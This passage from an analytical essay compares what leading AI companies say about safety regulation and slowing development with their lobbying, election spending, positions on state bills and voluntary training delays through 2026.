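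A purely strategic company would praise regulation in general but oppose specific bills, or endorse them only once they were sure to pass. It would prefer rules that it already met. It would leave unpopular lobbying to trade groups or let its executives fund it privately, and it would announce sacrifices when it had the least to lose by making them. Sincere companies sometimes do these things too, for example when a bill is badly written, so one instance is weak evidence that a company is insincere.

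### Three state bills

California's SB 1047, from 2024, is the most revealing state bill because it would have required the most of developers. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage.

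OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Altman had told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models, and SB 1047 required much less than a license. An honest preference for federal law could explain OpenAI's opposition, but Congress was not close to passing such a law.

Anthropic would not support SB 1047 until legislators changed it. It mainly objected to letting the state punish a developer for poor precautions before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of the changes it wanted, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

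A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill that mainly requires disclosure. Anthropic endorsed it shortly before the final votes. OpenAI did not formally oppose it but asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had made similar commitments to the federal government or under Europe's code of practice for AI.

New York's RAISE Act took a similar course. After the legislature passed it in June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complained that it was too broad and that smaller companies could face fines of millions of dollars for technical violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to SB 53 and signed it in December. Anthropic and OpenAI then welcomed the final version.

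| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Sought changes, then gave cautious support | Endorsed it | Criticized the first version, welcomed the final one |
| **OpenAI** | Opposed it | Asked for other commitments to count | Welcomed the final version |
| **Google** | Opposed it | Left most of the public argument to trade groups, which opposed it | Left most of the public argument to trade groups, which opposed it |
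| **Meta** | Opposed it | Left opposition to trade groups; called the signed law a positive step | An alliance it founded with IBM called the bill unworkable |
| **Musk or xAI** | Musk supported it | No prominent position | No prominent position |

Anthropic's record is better than its rivals', but less impressive than its endorsements suggest. SB 53 required few changes from Anthropic, which already published most of what the law requires. On the one bill that would have been expensive, it first asked for weaker enforcement. It now wants an agency that can stop a training run before any harm occurs, and Parekh reports that Amodei wants the California and New York laws strengthened. Between 2024 and 2026, the models became more dangerous and Anthropic moved into the lead, and either could explain why its position changed. Clark's complaint about RAISE is harder to reconcile with a plan to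 raise rivals' costs, since a company with that plan would have welcomed fines that hurt smaller competitors.

### The fight over preemption

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the provision. Amodei argued against it in the New York Times. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

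Opposing the moratorium was riskier for Anthropic than endorsing SB 53. The Trump administration, which wanted the moratorium, was a potential customer and had considerable power over AI companies. A company that cared only about its own position could have stayed silent and let the states oppose it on their own.

OpenAI had taken nearly the opposite position that March. It asked the White House to exempt developers from state AI rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. This weakens its argument against SB 1047, because it was no longer asking for a binding federal law to replace the state ones. OpenAI moved much closer to Anthropic's position in 2026, when it made its support for preemption conditional on a comprehensive federal law and endorsed more California bills. By then the public had turned against the industry and stricter laws had become more likely.

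The 2026 preemption proposals also differ from the moratorium. Mowshowitz says they "at least offer something in return", meaning some federal rules, but he would let those rules override state laws only on the specific matters they cover. Anthropic accepts a federal law only if states can go further. Meta and the funders of the largest AI campaign group have instead spent heavily on candidates.

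### Federal lobbying

Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, while Google spent about $6.5 million, about the same as in earlier years. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, the most of any big technology company and slightly more than Anthropic and OpenAI together spent in six months.

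These totals measure how much a company spends on access, not what it asks for. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards among the subjects that Anthropic raised in the second quarter. Google and Meta also lobby on privacy, taxes and many other subjects. The size of a lobbying operation still matters when a bill is in committee. Fortune (2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, employed 88 lobbyists in the first quarter and Meta employed 86. Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together had 133.

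### Election money

Election spending is easier to interpret because campaign groups support or oppose particular candidates. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms. The total includes money from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and from individuals such as Altman, Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The center, which wants stricter limits on political money, gives a useful measure of scale, but its total combines company and personal money and includes donations to groups that spent against each other.

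The largest group, Leading the Future, is a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the network's money to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to the company's investors, though news reports often say that OpenAI itself backs it. A rival network, Public First, supports tighter regulation.

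| Who paid | Whose money | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Meta** | The company's | $65 million allocated for 2026 | Electing state officials friendly to AI |
| **Anthropic** | The company's | At least $20 million | A nonprofit linked to Public First; not for use on elections |
| **Dario Amodei** | His own | $1 million | Public First |
| **Greg Brockman and OpenAI's investors** | Their own | Most of Leading the Future's early funding | Candidates who oppose strict state rules |

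*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* cites *The New York Times* for the Meta figure, which is about 11 times what Meta spent on federal lobbying in the third quarter. Stan (2026) writes in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the AI super PACs aim to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had written the RAISE Act in the New York State Assembly. Leading the Future spent heavily against him, Public First supported him, and he lost in June.

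This race is the clearest mismatch between statements and spending among the leading developers. OpenAI had welcomed the RAISE Act in December, but its president, Brockman, was funding a campaign against Bores, who wrote it. Brockman can reply that he was spending his own money, and that he supports federal rules and objects only to state ones. But Bores was running for the House of Representatives, where he would have written federal rules. Brockman later signed OpenAI's November essay calling for shared limits on capability. He may have changed his mind after the Hugging Face break-in, which came a month after the primary. If so, he could fund candidates who support such limits.

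Leading the Future became more cautious after the primaries. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the super PAC had spent $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October and still had $34 million in its latest accounts. It had also moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centers and AI. Leading the Future may be avoiding close races because its support could hurt a candidate, so its caution doesn't necessarily mean its goals have changed.

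Anthropic's gifts match its public position, but they don't prove that it is sincere, because a company that expected to profit from regulation would also fund Public First.

### What Anthropic gave up in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced several voluntary steps, including a six-week training delay, which Anthropic may extend, and a 14-day wait before new models help with AI research. Anthropic had also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. Some news reports treated these separate steps as one. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

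The release pause costs Anthropic money most directly, because the company cannot sell models it has not released. However, Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that its existing models remain available. The company therefore loses the difference between what the new models would have earned and what the old ones earn in the meantime. That could still be a lot if customers leave for a rival's newer model.

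Amodei calls the six-week training delay "very substantial", because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. But Lifland and his colleagues estimate that Anthropic misses only two or three days' worth of progress during those six weeks, which he thinks is slightly too low. If the forecasters are right, Anthropic misses so little progress that the delay neither hurts the company much nor does much to slow AI down.

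Moving staff may be a bigger sacrifice. Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and related work, and Nolan reports that it is moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Karpf saw entry-level jobs advertised at $400,000, and at that pay 100 people would cost at least $40 million a year. Their work on new models was probably worth much more than that, and a rival would gladly hire them.

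Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and planned to spend the next weeks refining them anyway. Outsiders cannot rule this out, although the embedded METR team is well placed to check. Someone replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. Anthropic now also has shareholders, who could sue if its chief executive misled them about something so important.

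The 14-day wait has a larger estimated effect than the training delay because it applies to every new frontier model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model and estimates that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The total is more than 14 days because each late model makes the next one later, but less than the sum of the waits because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

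That is a small fraction of the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometers per hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the September essay, he thought Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50. He now thinks the proposed speed is 85, and that the driver should stop. The comparison fairly reflects the size of the step. But Anthropic is testing a shorter version of a rule that it wants Congress to impose, and Lifland sees some value in the practice.

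### The public offering

Anthropic's public offering raised $81 billion, the most on record, and its shares began trading on 19 November (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Amodei disclosed the training delay 11 days later, when the news could no longer reduce what the company raised. The sacrifice would have been more convincing if Anthropic had announced it before the sale.

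If Anthropic was worth roughly $1 trillion, as the Campaign Legal Center estimated in September, the 7% or 8% rise in its shares on the morning of the announcement added at least $70 billion to its value. In terms of the earlier example, the goodwill was worth more than the cost, so a purely strategic company might have made the same announcement. But Nolan reports that rumors of an encryption breakthrough at Anthropic had circulated over the weekend, and some investors may have bought shares because of them.

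Anthropic's offering is poor evidence of whether its conduct matches what it says, because Amodei's theory of how the company does good would justify almost any step that helped it commercially. He believes that a responsible company has more influence on the others when it leads, so it needs money to stay ahead. Someone who accepts this theory will see the offering as part of the safety plan. Amodei admits that there is "a real tension here", because being ahead also speeds up the field.

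Promises are better evidence of a company's sincerity once keeping them would hurt its business. In 2022 Anthropic finished an early version of Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and held it back partly to avoid starting a race. It probably lost the chance to lead the consumer market as a result, and had little public reputation to gain from waiting. But in February 2026 it dropped its core pledge to stop training if safeguards were not ready, just as the pledge was becoming likely to matter. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes has, but thinks at other times it has not.

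### OpenAI's pause and proposals

OpenAI did not disclose its September training pause until 30 November. If the pause was substantial, it is good evidence of concern, because a company earns no goodwill from a pause it keeps secret. But rivals could not follow OpenAI's example while they didn't know about it. The pause also came after the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI had reason to fear lawsuits and another incident, so it might have paused only to protect itself.

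Altman decided not to sell shares in 2026, which looks like the reverse of Anthropic's choice. The decision may have done little to limit OpenAI's funding, because the company could still raise money from private investors.

Much of what OpenAI has said about pace commits it to action only later, or only with others. In a statement supporting the employees' letter in July, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said that the world might need to slow AI "at some point in the future". More recently its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared limits based partly on perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

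Pachocki published a graph showing that OpenAI's progress on this measure had sped up remarkably. He also named several weaknesses in his own proposal, including that developers' scores are hard to compare and that the limit would miss improvements made after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a developer could deliberately build a very capable model that scored badly. They think the limit would still help. Publishing the graph was a small sacrifice for OpenAI, because it gave competitors useful information and critics an argument for slowing the company down. OpenAI gives up nothing under the limit until it adopts a number.

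### Google, Meta and xAI

Google has given up the least to support a slower pace. Hassabis endorsed the direction of Amodei's plan, but Google has not announced a training delay like Anthropic's or OpenAI's. It could afford one more easily than either of them because most of its profits come from advertising. Hassabis may well be as worried as Amodei, but Sundar Pichai runs the company, and Google's lobbyists opposed SB 1047 and favored the moratorium on state laws.

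Meta's conduct matches its words more closely than OpenAI's does. Zuckerberg opposes a coordinated slowdown, and Meta has fought binding rules and in 2025 refused to sign Europe's code of practice. But this consistency is weak evidence of sincerity, because opposing a slowdown also serves Meta's commercial interest. It would be better evidence than the Muse delay if Meta stopped training a model whose dangers fell on other people, or if its independent directors blocked a release that Zuckerberg wanted.

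xAI's conduct falls far short of what it says. Musk did support SB 1047, which most of the industry opposed. But xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished safety policy, and that July it released Grok 4 without the safety report that other leading developers usually publish. It signed only the safety chapter of Europe's code. At the end of 2025 it sued to block a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, a far lighter requirement than anything in Amodei's plan.
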